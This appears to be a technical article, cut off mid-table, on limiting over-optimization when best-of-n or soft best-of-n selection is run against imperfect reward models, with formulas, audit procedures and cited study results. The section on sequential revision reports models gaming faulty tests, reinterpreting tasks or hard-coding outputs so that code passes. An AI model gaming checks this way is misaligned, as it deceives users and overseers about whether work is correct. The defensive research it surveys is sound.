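# Limiting the exploitation of imperfect scores at inference time, without retraining the model

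## What goes wrong when a fixed model is searched against an imperfect score

A language model can give many different answers to the same prompt, some better than others. A company that deploys the model can therefore generate several answers, score each one automatically and show the user the highest-scoring one. This requires no further training and often improves results. But the score only approximates what the company wants, and beyond some point, searching harder for high scores produces worse answers. Researchers call this *over-optimization* or *reward hacking*. The company can limit it without changing the model, for example by generating fewer answers or combining several scorers, though such measures may lose some of the search's benefit.

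### Base model, proxy score and true quality

The *base model* is the fixed language model that generates candidate responses. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and each run draws one response from that distribution. *True quality* is what the deployer wants from a response, such as a correct proof or a program that does what the customer asked for. Measuring it usually takes an expert or a long test, so nobody can do it for every response as requests come in.

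The deployer therefore relies on a *proxy score*, a number that a computer can produce for any response. The score comes from an *evaluator*, which may be a *reward model* (a network trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses), a *judge* (a language model prompted to grade) or a suite of automatic tests. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) attributes the errors of proxy scores to a shortage of good human labels and the difficulty of turning a goal such as safety into a number.

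The simplest way to use a proxy score is *best-of-n*:

1. Draw n responses to the prompt independently from the base model.
2. Compute the proxy score of each response.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

At n = 1, best-of-n sampling is the same as sampling from the base model. How much a larger n can help depends on *coverage*, the probability that the base model gives to good responses. If one response in fifty is good, a pool of four contains at least one good response about 8 percent of the time, and a pool of 256 does more than 99 percent of the time. Even when the pool contains a good response, the evaluator may not give it the top score.

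### Why the winner's score is too high

When bidders in an auction all estimate the value of the same item, the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated it. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, and Khalaf and colleagues apply the idea to best-of-n. A response can reach the top of the pool because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and the top score in a large pool usually reflects both. The effect is a case of regression to the mean. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that management research has other names for it, including the optimizer's curse and post-decision surprise.

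Suppose that true quality varies among the base model's responses with a standard deviation of 1, that the evaluator adds an independent error with the same standard deviation, and that both are normally distributed. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), the largest of n standard normal draws averages about 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16, so the highest score averages about 1.46 with 4 responses and 2.50 with 16. Because quality and error vary equally, on average half of the highest score is true quality and half is error. Going from 4 to 16 responses therefore raises the selected response's average true quality from 0.73 to 1.25, and raises the average overstatement by the same amount.

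Hu and Tang also measured the curse in practice, using instructions rather than responses as the candidates. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items, and checked accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. The final score overstated that accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection items, but by only 1 to 5 points with 256, because averaging over more items reduces the noise. Noise in a reward model's scores can't be reduced as easily, since scoring the same response again normally gives the same number.

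In the calculation above, true quality still rises with n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that this holds generally for normally distributed quality with independent normal error: the noise wastes part of the search but never turns a gain into a loss. For true quality to fall, something else must go wrong, and they mainly suspect errors that grow where the search leaves familiar ground. Their illustration is length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to score length itself, and a wide search will then turn up very long answers for which the rule no longer holds. (How to test a score for errors at its top end is the subject of the next section.)

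Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put the two effects of a larger pool into one bound. For quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall of best-of-n against a good comparison policy is at most of the order of

C/n + ε√n,

leaving out constants and a logarithm. Here C is large when coverage is poor, and ε is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the score on the base model's own responses. The term C/n shrinks as the pool grows and good responses appear in it. The term ε√n grows, because a larger pool reaches further into the rare responses on which the score may be badly wrong. The bound describes the worst case, but it is not idle: Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the loss really does grow with √n.

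### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, were the first to measure the whole curve carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its "gold" score as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters then generated the candidates, with n as high as 60,000.

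As n grew, the average proxy score kept rising, while the average gold score rose to a peak and then fell. Larger proxy models and more training data improved gold scores and reduced over-optimization, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, with a gold score slightly higher than the sponge's. The gold-score curve for a single prompt is therefore jagged, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

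Khalaf and colleagues use the term *hacking threshold* for the strength of selection at which true quality peaks. They also describe cases without such a peak, in which true quality rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls first and recovers later.

The 2022 experiment used models that are now small and old. Its gold standard was itself a reward model, so the experiment could not measure any gap between that model's scores and what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and n up to 8,192. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold score grew roughly with √(log M), so more preference data raises the peak, but slowly. For the smallest proxy, this formula fits barely better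 than a plain logarithm, while growth in proportion to M or √M fits far worse. Because their gold standard was also a model, they could not measure the gap between its scores and what people want either.

### Measuring how far selection moves the output

The number n is a poor measure of the strength of selection, because going from 1 to 16 candidates changes the output far more than going from 1,001 to 1,016. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the distribution of selected responses, q, and the base model's own distribution, p:

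KL(q‖p) = average of log( q(y) / p(y) ) over responses y drawn from q.

The divergence is in *nats* when calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero if selection changes nothing, and it grows as selection favours responses that the base model rarely gives. If it is small, the base model's abilities are probably largely intact.

For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Rank all possible responses by proxy score and give each its percentile u, between 0 and 1. For a single draw from the base model, u is uniform. The highest of n draws has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives

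KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

This comes to about 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16, 4.55 at n = 256 and only about 10 at n = 60,000.

Many papers, including that of Gao and colleagues, treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general it is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n can at most make the higher-scoring output certain, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 4.55 at n = 256 and keeps growing. The formula is nearly exact when the same response is unlikely to appear twice in the pool, which is normal for long free text but not for one-word answers.

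With this measure Gao and colleagues could describe the gold curve in one line. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in gold score over the base model, and α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The peak lies at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, which means four times the divergence. If the peak is at n = 16, for instance, the formula puts the point of no gain near n = 4,200. Moderate overshooting is therefore much less harmful than a very large pool.

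In their comparison of two base models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so a larger base model did not by itself make a wider search safe. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning, which does change the weights, reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement.

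### Two routes to exploitation

Best-of-n is a form of *parallel selection*, in which the model generates candidates independently and an evaluator picks among them. The alternative is *sequential revision*, in which each *feedback round* consists of an evaluator scoring or commenting on an output and the model writing a new version. Neither method needs a weight update. Parallel selection shifts the distribution of outputs towards the score's errors just by changing which responses reach the user. In sequential revision, the feedback enters the model's prompt, so the same weights produce different text.

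Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, made this point about revision and observed the effect in essays that a model rewrote to satisfy a judge. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, took 184 programming problems and changed the expected outputs of two tests in each, so that a correct program would fail both. After every attempt, the model saw one failed test and could revise its program. Accuracy on correct hidden tests declined over the rounds for all six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of 2025. Claude's accuracy kept falling from round to round but kept improving on problems with intact tests, which points to the faulty tests as the cause. Crude tricks such as hard-coding the expected output were relatively rare. More often, the models reinterpreted the task so that the wrong test seemed right,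 which is harder for a deployer to notice when reading the code.

### Protection and capability cost

Measures against over-optimization can be compared by their protection and their capability loss. *Protection* is how much higher true quality is with the measure than with plain best-of-n at the same large budget. *Capability loss* is how much lower true quality is with the measure than with plain best-of-n at the n where it performs best, and the measure's added computing and labelling are counted alongside this loss. If plain best-of-n peaks at 70 percent correct and drops to 60 percent at n = 1,000, a measure that reaches 68 percent at n = 1,000 has a protection of 8 points and a capability loss of 2 points, plus its added computing and labelling.

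How much a cautious selection rule protects against an imperfect score depends heavily on the reward model. Huang and colleagues tested one such rule on school mathematics problems with 8,192 candidates each. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-n ended 5.6 percent below the base model's accuracy and the cautious rule ended 0.9 percent above it, a difference of about 6.5 points. With the largest of their four reward models, both methods gained 12 to 13 percent, and plain best-of-n's small lead was within the margin of error. A deployer with a good reward model may have little to protect against at that number of candidates.

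"Without retraining" means that the base model's weights stay fixed. Some measures still fit a few weights, such as those for averaging several evaluators, or train a small auxiliary network alongside the evaluator. Others need an *audit set*, a small set of prompts whose responses have trusted labels of true quality. The reward model usually stays fixed too, partly because training a good one can cost about as much as training a base language model, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). That paper proposes a measure that leaves the reward model unchanged.

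## Testing the score at its top end and capping the number of candidates

Before using best-of-n, a deployer needs to know whether the score is reliable for the highest-scoring responses, and how large n should be. A reward model's published accuracy isn't enough to determine either, because it is an average over good, mediocre and bad responses, while best-of-n returns only responses from the very top of the ranking. A deployer can determine both with an audit set that has enough responses per prompt to measure the score's reliability at the top.

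### How true quality depends on n

Let Q(u) be the average true quality of the responses at percentile u of the proxy score, where u again runs from 0 to 1. Q rises over the whole range if the score is perfect, but is flat or falls in places if the score is flawed.

The winner's percentile has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, as in the calculation of KL divergence, so the winner's average true quality is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

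Khalaf and colleagues used this formula to study the hacking threshold. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turned it into a test that a deployer can run. The formula uses only the ranking of the scores, so stretching or shifting them without changing the ranking makes no difference. The weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ is largest near u = 1, and the winner comes from the top 1/n of the ranking at least 63 percent of the time, so V(n) depends mainly on the candidates in that top 1/n.

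Suppose that Q(u) = u, except that the responses in the top 1 percent of scores are worthless and have a true quality of 0. The integral then runs only up to 0.99, which gives

V(n) = n/(n+1) · 0.99ⁿ⁺¹.

| n | V(n) without the flaw | V(n) with the flaw | Chance that the winner is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 10% |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 28% |
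| 64 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 47% |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 92% |

True quality peaks at 0.814, at both n = 9 and n = 10. By n = 64 almost all of the gain is gone, and at n = 256 the result is far worse than a single random response. Yet if quality follows the percentile exactly everywhere else, this score still puts 98 percent of pairs in the right order, which would be an excellent result on an ordinary accuracy test.

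The same reasoning gives the value of one more response. An extra response changes the result only if it beats the current winner. All n current responses lie below percentile u and the newcomer above it with probability uⁿ(1−u), so

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1−u) dQ(u).

The factor uⁿ(1−u) is largest at u = n/(n+1). Going from 9 to 10 responses therefore helps if Q is rising around the 90th percentile, and going from 99 to 100 helps if Q is rising around the 99th. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) never changes direction more times than Q does. If Q never falls, increasing n never lowers V(n). If Q rises and then falls, V(n) has a single peak, and the deployer can stop at the first n where another response doesn't help.

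Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger result, that V(n) has at most one peak or trough for any true quality Q. This result fails when Q has several turns. If Q rises, drops around the 90th percentile and recovers in the top 0.1 percent, V(n) can rise, fall and rise again. Q can take such a shape through averaging, for example when easy prompts peak early and hard prompts peak late. Plotting the groups separately is then safer.

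### Which errors make true quality fall

As the previous section explained, normally distributed errors that are independent of quality waste part of the search but never reverse its gains. Other errors can reverse them because of how extreme scores arise.

Suppose half of the responses to a task are correct, with a quality of 1, and the other half are incorrect, with a quality of 0. If the score is quality plus error, a response with a score of 5 is either correct with an error of 4 or incorrect with an error of 5. The odds that it is correct depend on how much rarer an error of 5 is than an error of 4. The table gives these odds for errors with a scale of 1, and the general behaviour that Gui and colleagues derive when quality has upper and lower limits.

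| Errors | Odds that a response scoring 5 is correct | True quality as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90 to 1 | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 2.7 to 1 | Rises to a plateau |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 2.2 to 1 | Rises, then returns to the base model's average |
| Normal, but twice as widely spread for incorrect responses | 1 to 65 | Can fall below random choice |

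With normal errors, the odds that a top-scoring candidate is correct improve as the score rises, because each further step of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last. With Laplace errors, each step reduces it by the same factor, so the odds stay at 2.7 to 1 and about 73 percent of the top scorers are correct, however large the pool. With heavy tails, an error of 20 is almost as likely as one of 19, so the odds at a score of 20 are 1.2 to 1, and at still higher scores they approach those of a random draw.

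The last row is the most dangerous. At a score of 2, a response is twice as likely to be correct as incorrect, so a small pool of candidates improves the output. But very high scores come almost entirely from the group whose scores vary more. If the evaluator's errors are largest on bad responses, searching a large pool selects bad responses, even when the errors are normally distributed.

Gui and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated pools of up to 512 candidates. True quality clearly declined in 24 of the 54 main settings, all with heavy-tailed errors. A higher correlation between score and quality delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in true quality from 12 candidates to 32 and reduced the subsequent loss from 0.50 to 0.30, on a scale where quality has a standard deviation of 1. In a separate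 test where errors were largest on bad responses, true quality declined in four of six settings. In the worst of these, it ended below that of a randomly chosen response. In another, it declined even though the score ordered 83 percent of pairs correctly.

### Why an audit cannot vouch for a larger n

Suppose the flaw affects only the top 0.01 percent of scores. The highest-scoring candidate comes from that slice 0.3 percent of the time with 32 candidates and 63 percent of the time with 10,000. With 32 candidates, the flaw can therefore lower average quality by at most 0.3 points on a 100-point scale. An audit with 32 responses per prompt would almost certainly miss the flaw, even though it affects most selections at 10,000.

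Gui and colleagues generalize this result. For any quality curve and any pool size, a second curve exists that has nearly the same V(n) up to that size but later falls back to the average. A very small share of heavy-tailed errors is enough to cause this drop, for example when the evaluator occasionally gives a garbled response an absurdly high score. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because 1,000 prompts with 32 responses each still only reach the top thirty-second of each prompt's ranking. A deployer who plans to use n = 256 therefore needs at least 256 responses per audit prompt and should not extend a rising curve beyond the data.

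### Choosing a cap on one half and checking it on the other

The procedure of Gui and colleagues has five steps:

1. Generate K responses to each audit prompt, score them and label the true quality of each.
2. Divide the audit set into two halves.
3. On the first half, compute the *tail excess*, which is the average true quality of the top-scoring responses minus the average of all responses.
4. If the tail excess is negative, cap n at the value that gives the highest V(n) on this half. Otherwise keep the planned n.
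5. On the second half, compare true quality at the cap with true quality at the planned n. Then swap the halves and repeat.

The same pool of K responses to a prompt gives an unbiased estimate of V(n) for every n up to K. With the responses sorted from lowest score to highest, let q_j be the true quality of the jth response. In a random subset of n responses, the jth response has the highest score with probability C(j−1, n−1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is the sum of the q_j weighted by these probabilities.

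The second half of the audit set guards against the winner's curse, which also applies to picking the highest point of a noisy curve. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues covered in the next section, searches for the same peak using paired proxy and true scores.

The trigger in step 4 is rather coarse. Gui and colleagues computed the tail excess from the top eighth of responses (4 of 32). In the worked example above, the top eighth has an average quality of 0.86 against an overall average of 0.49, so its tail excess is strongly positive. The procedure would therefore keep n = 32, with a quality of 0.70, although n = 10 would give 0.81. A deployer who already has the labels can look at the whole estimated curve and compute the tail excess for roughly the top 1/n of responses.

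### How often the audit finds a problem

Gui and colleagues applied the procedure to PPE, a public collection with 32 responses per prompt. The responses came from four base models: Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. The five tasks, with about 500 prompts each, were competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), Python programming (MBPP+) and following instructions exactly (IFEval). Thirteen reward models scored the responses to each task, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

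The tail excess was negative in 6 of the 65 combinations, all in programming. Only one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, showed a statistically clear rise and fall. Its accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. Three others made the output worse from the second candidate onwards. By n = 32, Starling-7B had lost 16.5 points, InternLM2-7B 17.1, and Nemotron-340B 7.6. Nemotron-340B has 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the loss. The remaining two lost about 4 points, but the evidence was weaker.

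The high-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs and more often came with explanatory text around the code, but they less often contained examples or checks. These are correlations, and Gui and colleagues do not claim that length or polish caused the high scores.

The problem also depended on which base model generated the responses. On programming tasks, Eurus had a tail excess of +13 points for responses from Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points for responses from Claude 3 Haiku. The tail excess of the other five reward models also changed sign from one base model to another. A deployer therefore has to audit the reward model together with the base model whose responses it will score, and repeat the audit when either changes.

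A simpler statistic, *rank accuracy*, worked nearly as well as tail excess. It is the share of pairs, one better and one worse response, in which the better response gets the higher score. Gui and colleagues tested how well each statistic predicted where a cap would clearly help on the other half of the data, using the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Tail excess reached 0.983 and rank accuracy 0.972, a difference well within the margin of error. The two performed similarly because the reward models in the six failures scored code poorly in general, not only at the top. Their rank accuracy ranged from 39 to 54 percent, while guessing would give 50. The hidden flaw in the worked example is possible in theory but did not appear in this collection.

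A deployer who knows that an evaluator's rank accuracy on the task is close to 50 percent already has most of the warning that the tail excess would give. The labelled ranking adds an estimate of how large n can be.

Averaged over all 65 combinations, the cap raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points compared with always using n = 32. In the six problem cases, the gain was 9.2 points. Gui and colleagues compared the cap with a form of soft selection, which draws at random among the candidates, favouring high ranks. With its strength tuned on the same labels, soft selection gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 points in the six cases, so the two methods performed almost equally. Where the cap applies, it requires fewer responses, while soft selection still generated all 32.

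Labelling takes the most work. An audit of 512 prompts with 32 responses each needs 16,384 labels. In mathematics and programming, answer keys and test suites supply these with almost no extra work, but people would have to label advice or essays by hand.

In a test with larger pools from the same paper, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 school mathematics problems, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models received both question and answer, none of the eight accuracy curves showed a statistically clear decline. The one clear failure occurred when the Tulu 3 8B reward model received the MATH answers without the questions. Its accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256.

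The missing question did not fully explain the decline. When Gui and colleagues kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a placeholder, they found no clear decline. In the failing condition, the answer had taken the place of the user's message, a format the reward model does not normally receive. An evaluator that works well in its usual format may therefore become exploitable if the deployer's software calls it incorrectly.

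### Why other studies find frequent decline

Six problem cases out of 65 seems few beside the studies in the previous section, where decline was the normal result. Part of the explanation is the quality of the evaluators. Khalaf and colleagues found declines with reward models of only 44 million parameters, and in the runs they highlight they had deliberately corrupted a quarter of the training labels. The weak reward model with which Huang and colleagues saw accuracy fall had 1.4 billion parameters. With each of their three larger ones, of 2 to 7 billion parameters, accuracy ended above the base model's on all the benchmarks. (These figures compare the end of the curve with its start, so they could hide a fall from a higher peak.)

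Pool size also matters. Khalaf and colleagues had 12,600 responses per prompt and Gao and colleagues used even larger pools, while the public collection has at most 32. In another experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made a score wrong only for its top 5 percent of responses. A tuned soft selection began to beat best-of-n by about 10 percent at around n = 50. At n = 50, best-of-n picks a response from the faulty 5 percent more than 90 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent at n = 4.

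The studies also used different tasks. Gui and colleagues used only tasks whose answers a program can check, whereas Gao and colleagues and Khalaf and colleagues used open-ended instructions and treated a second reward model's score as the true quality. The low failure rate on mathematics and science questions is therefore weak evidence that failures would be rare on essays or advice.

Averages over many prompts can also hide declines on individual ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, 2026) used a public set with 10,000 responses to each problem. It covers 2,878 pairs of a problem and a base model, from mathematics, formal proof and programming contests. They scored the responses with six reward models from the top of a 2025 leaderboard. For the four whose full results they tabulate, average accuracy rose with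 every doubling of n from 32 to 8,192. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, for example, it rose from 33.5 to 39.5 percent.

On the problems where over-optimization occurred, the same reward model's accuracy rose from 15.7 percent at n = 32 to 16.2 percent at n = 256, then fell to 4.9 percent at n = 8,192. Some of this fall is expected because the group includes only problems where over-optimization occurred. With 8,192 draws from 10,000 responses, the selected response is nearly always one of the same few top scorers, so accuracy on any single problem is close to either 0 or 100 percent. Still, over-optimization is more common than average accuracy suggests. With current reward models and checkable tasks, average accuracy rarely declines outside programming, but accuracy on particular problems often does once n reaches the thousands.

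Hard prompts are especially exposed to errors in the score. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) considers a system that accepts the highest-scoring response if its score is above a threshold and otherwise rejects it. The paper shows that, for a fixed number of good responses in the pool, adding candidates can only raise the chance of accepting a bad one. If the pool contains no good response and each bad one has a 1 percent chance of passing the threshold, the system accepts a bad response just over a quarter of the time at n = 32 and 92 percent of the time at n = 256. The user then receives a wrong answer that the system has approved, when the system could have reported that it had no good answer.

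### The contest between correct and incorrect responses

Yano and colleagues explain the declines on individual problems by comparing the highest score among the correct responses with the highest among the incorrect ones. Best-of-n succeeds if the former is higher. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct responses, and μ_w and σ_w for incorrect ones. The highest of n normal draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations, so the outcome depends mainly on the means when there are few candidates, but mainly on the standard deviations when there are many.

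This gives four patterns:

- Correct responses have the higher mean and the wider spread: accuracy rises throughout.
- Correct responses have the higher mean, but incorrect ones the wider spread: accuracy rises and then falls.
- Incorrect responses have the higher mean, but correct ones the wider spread: accuracy falls and then recovers.
- Incorrect responses have the higher mean and the wider spread: accuracy falls throughout.

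In the second pattern, the incorrect responses catch up when the two highest scores are equal, that is, when μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n). Solving for n gives

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

The formula leaves out the proportion of correct responses. Yano and colleagues found that including this proportion hardly changed the accuracy of the method they built on the formula.

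In tests of six reward models on three combinations of benchmark and base model, correct responses had the higher mean score in all 18 cases, and incorrect responses had the wider spread in 16. The dangerous last row of the error table is thus the usual one. When problems were analyzed individually, 71 percent of cases fell into the second pattern, in which accuracy should eventually decline.

However, the decline may not start until the number of responses is very large. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen, n* calculated from the measured averages is about 125 for school mathematics and roughly 25,000 for the harder MATH problems, both with responses from Llama 3 8B. These figures are rough because the formula applies to single problems, not to averages over them, but they help explain why pools of 32 or 256 responses show so few declines in mathematics.

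The exponential also makes n* very sensitive to error. If the true difference between the two spreads were 10 percent larger, n* would drop from 25,000 to about 4,000. Real scores are often not normally distributed, either. For the same reward model, the scores of incorrect responses passed a statistical test for a normal distribution on only 9 percent of the problems tested, and for a skewed normal distribution on 41 percent.

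### Stopping early without labels

Yano and colleagues turn the formula into a stopping rule that needs no labels. The system generates responses one after another and scores them. After at least 32 responses, it fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct responses. If the distribution with the lower mean has the wider spread and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of responses so far, the system stops and returns the highest-scoring response. Otherwise it keeps generating responses, up to the planned n.

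The table shows accuracy in percent at a planned n of 8,192, with and without the rule.

| Reward model | All problems: plain | All problems: early stopping | Problems with decline: plain | Problems with decline: early stopping | Computing saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 37.3 | 37.3 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 37.5 | 37.6 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 39.5 | 39.4 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 28% |
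| Llama 3.1 8B (Allen Institute) | 34.3 | 35.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 32% |

Over all problems, the rule mainly saves computation. Accuracy changes little, though it can drop slightly at smaller budgets. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model at n = 1,024, for example, it was 37.5 percent instead of 37.9. On the declining problems, the rule offers modest protection. With the smallest reward model, it adds 4.3 points at n = 8,192, but accuracy is still about 8 points below the 16.3 percent that plain best-of-n scored on the same problems at n = 256.

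A fixed cap of 256 would avoid that loss, but it would lower accuracy over all problems from 37.3 to 35.1 percent, because many other problems still benefit from a larger pool. Since no single n suits every problem, it makes sense to choose n separately for each prompt. With the same average number of responses, the rule also did better than five versions of an earlier stopping method once that average exceeded about 100. At an average of 1,024 responses, it reached 33.9 percent, compared with 32.2 percent for the best of the five.

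The rule's weak point is its assumption that the higher group of scores belongs to the correct responses. In these data, the incorrect responses had the higher mean score in 11 percent of cases. In most of those cases the rule never stops early, so it does no more harm than plain best-of-n. It can do harm when the correct responses have a lower mean but a wider spread, because it then stops before accuracy recovers. This happened in 1.4 percent of cases. Yano and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum gap between the two means, which cuts the figure to 0.4 percent, but the rule then catches fewer declines in accuracy.

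Scores without labels cannot show whether an evaluator favours wrong answers. In the programming failures of Gui and colleagues, four of the six reward models ranked wrong programs above right ones more often than not, so a stopping rule that relies on the higher-scoring group would probably not have stopped. Gui and colleagues also tried to predict failures from the spread of the highest scores alone, and did worse than chance (area under the curve 0.355). *Best-of-Tails* (2026), covered in a later section, also adapts to the shape of the scores without labels, selecting more cautiously when their tail is heavy. A new task should therefore start with a labelled audit, even a small one. If the audit shows that correct responses score higher on average, the stopping rule can save computation by stopping before the cap on individual prompts.

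## Drawing at random among high scorers: soft best-of-n

A cap on n limits over-optimization by leaving fewer responses to choose from. *Soft best-of-n* keeps the large pool and draws the answer at random, with better odds for higher scores, so an overrated response with the top score isn't returned every time.

### How the draw works

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) defines the method, which differs from plain best-of-n only in the last step. After generating and scoring n responses, the system returns one at random, choosing response i with probability

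exp(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λrⱼ),

where rᵢ is the proxy score of response i.

The number λ (lambda) sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, so the output is the same as a single response from the base model. As λ grows without limit, the highest scorer's probability approaches 1 and the method becomes plain best-of-n. (Papers differ in notation. Verdun and colleagues divide the score by λ, so their high λ means a softer choice, while Khalaf and colleagues multiply by it, as here.)

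Suppose a pool holds five candidates, and the evaluator badly overrates the last one.

| Candidate | Proxy score | True quality | Probability at λ = 2 | Probability at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.2 | 6% | under 0.1% |
| B | 0.40 | 0.5 | 12% | under 0.1% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.7 | 18% | 0.1% |
| D | 0.85 | 0.9 | 29% | 11.9% |
| E | 0.95 | 0.3 | 35% | 88.0% |

A random pick has an average true quality of 0.52. Soft selection raises this to 0.56 at λ = 2 but lowers it to 0.37 at λ = 20, and plain best-of-5 always returns E, which has a quality of 0.30. The relative chances of two candidates depend only on the difference between their scores. A candidate that scores 0.1 higher than another is 1.2 times as likely to be picked at λ = 2 and 7.4 times as likely at λ = 20.

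*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent procedure that adds noise to each score and returns the response with the highest total. The noise must be drawn from a Gumbel distribution and divided by λ. Soft best-of-n is therefore plain best-of-n with deliberately noisy scores. Because the noise is on the scale of 1/λ, it often overturns a narrow lead but rarely a wide one.

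### The distribution it approximates

If λ stays fixed and n grows, the distribution of selected responses approaches the *tilted distribution*

p_λ(y) = p(y) · exp(λ r(y)) / Z,

where p is the base model's distribution, r(y) is the proxy score of response y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Sampling from p_λ directly is impractical because Z is a sum over every possible response. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) lists soft best-of-n among the practical approximations, which need only samples from the base model and their scores.

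The tilted distribution is the best compromise between a high score and a small KL divergence. Inserting its definition into the formula for KL divergence gives, for any distribution q,

(average score under q) − (1/λ) · KL(q‖p) = (1/λ) · [log Z − KL(q‖p_λ)].

The left side is the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, an objective that many training methods also use. On the right side, only the last term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at q = p_λ. No other distribution with the same KL divergence from the base model has a higher average proxy score. The proof concerns only the proxy score, so it doesn't show which λ gives the best true quality.

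Verdun and colleagues also show how fast soft best-of-n approaches this target. The divergence between the two is at most

log(1 + v/n),

where v is the variance of exp(λr) divided by the square of its mean. The gap therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and they prove that no faster rate holds in general. How large n has to be depends heavily on the scores. For scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 10, v can be as high as about 5,500 in the worst case, and the bound then falls to 0.1 nats only at about 52,000 responses. If the scores are percentiles, v is about 4, and 40 responses are enough.

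### What happens in a very large pool

In the previous section's example, true quality equals the score's percentile except in the top 1 percent, where the responses are worthless. Plain best-of-n peaked at 0.814 with 9 or 10 candidates and fell to 0.08 with 256. The table compares soft selection from a very large pool, using percentiles as scores, with plain best-of-n where n equals λ.

| λ | Soft selection, very large pool | Plain best-of-n with n = λ |
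|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.634 | 0.647 |
| 5 | 0.758 | 0.785 |
| 10 | 0.805 | 0.814 |
| 20 | 0.770 | 0.771 |
| 50 | 0.588 | 0.587 |
| 100 | 0.361 | 0.359 |

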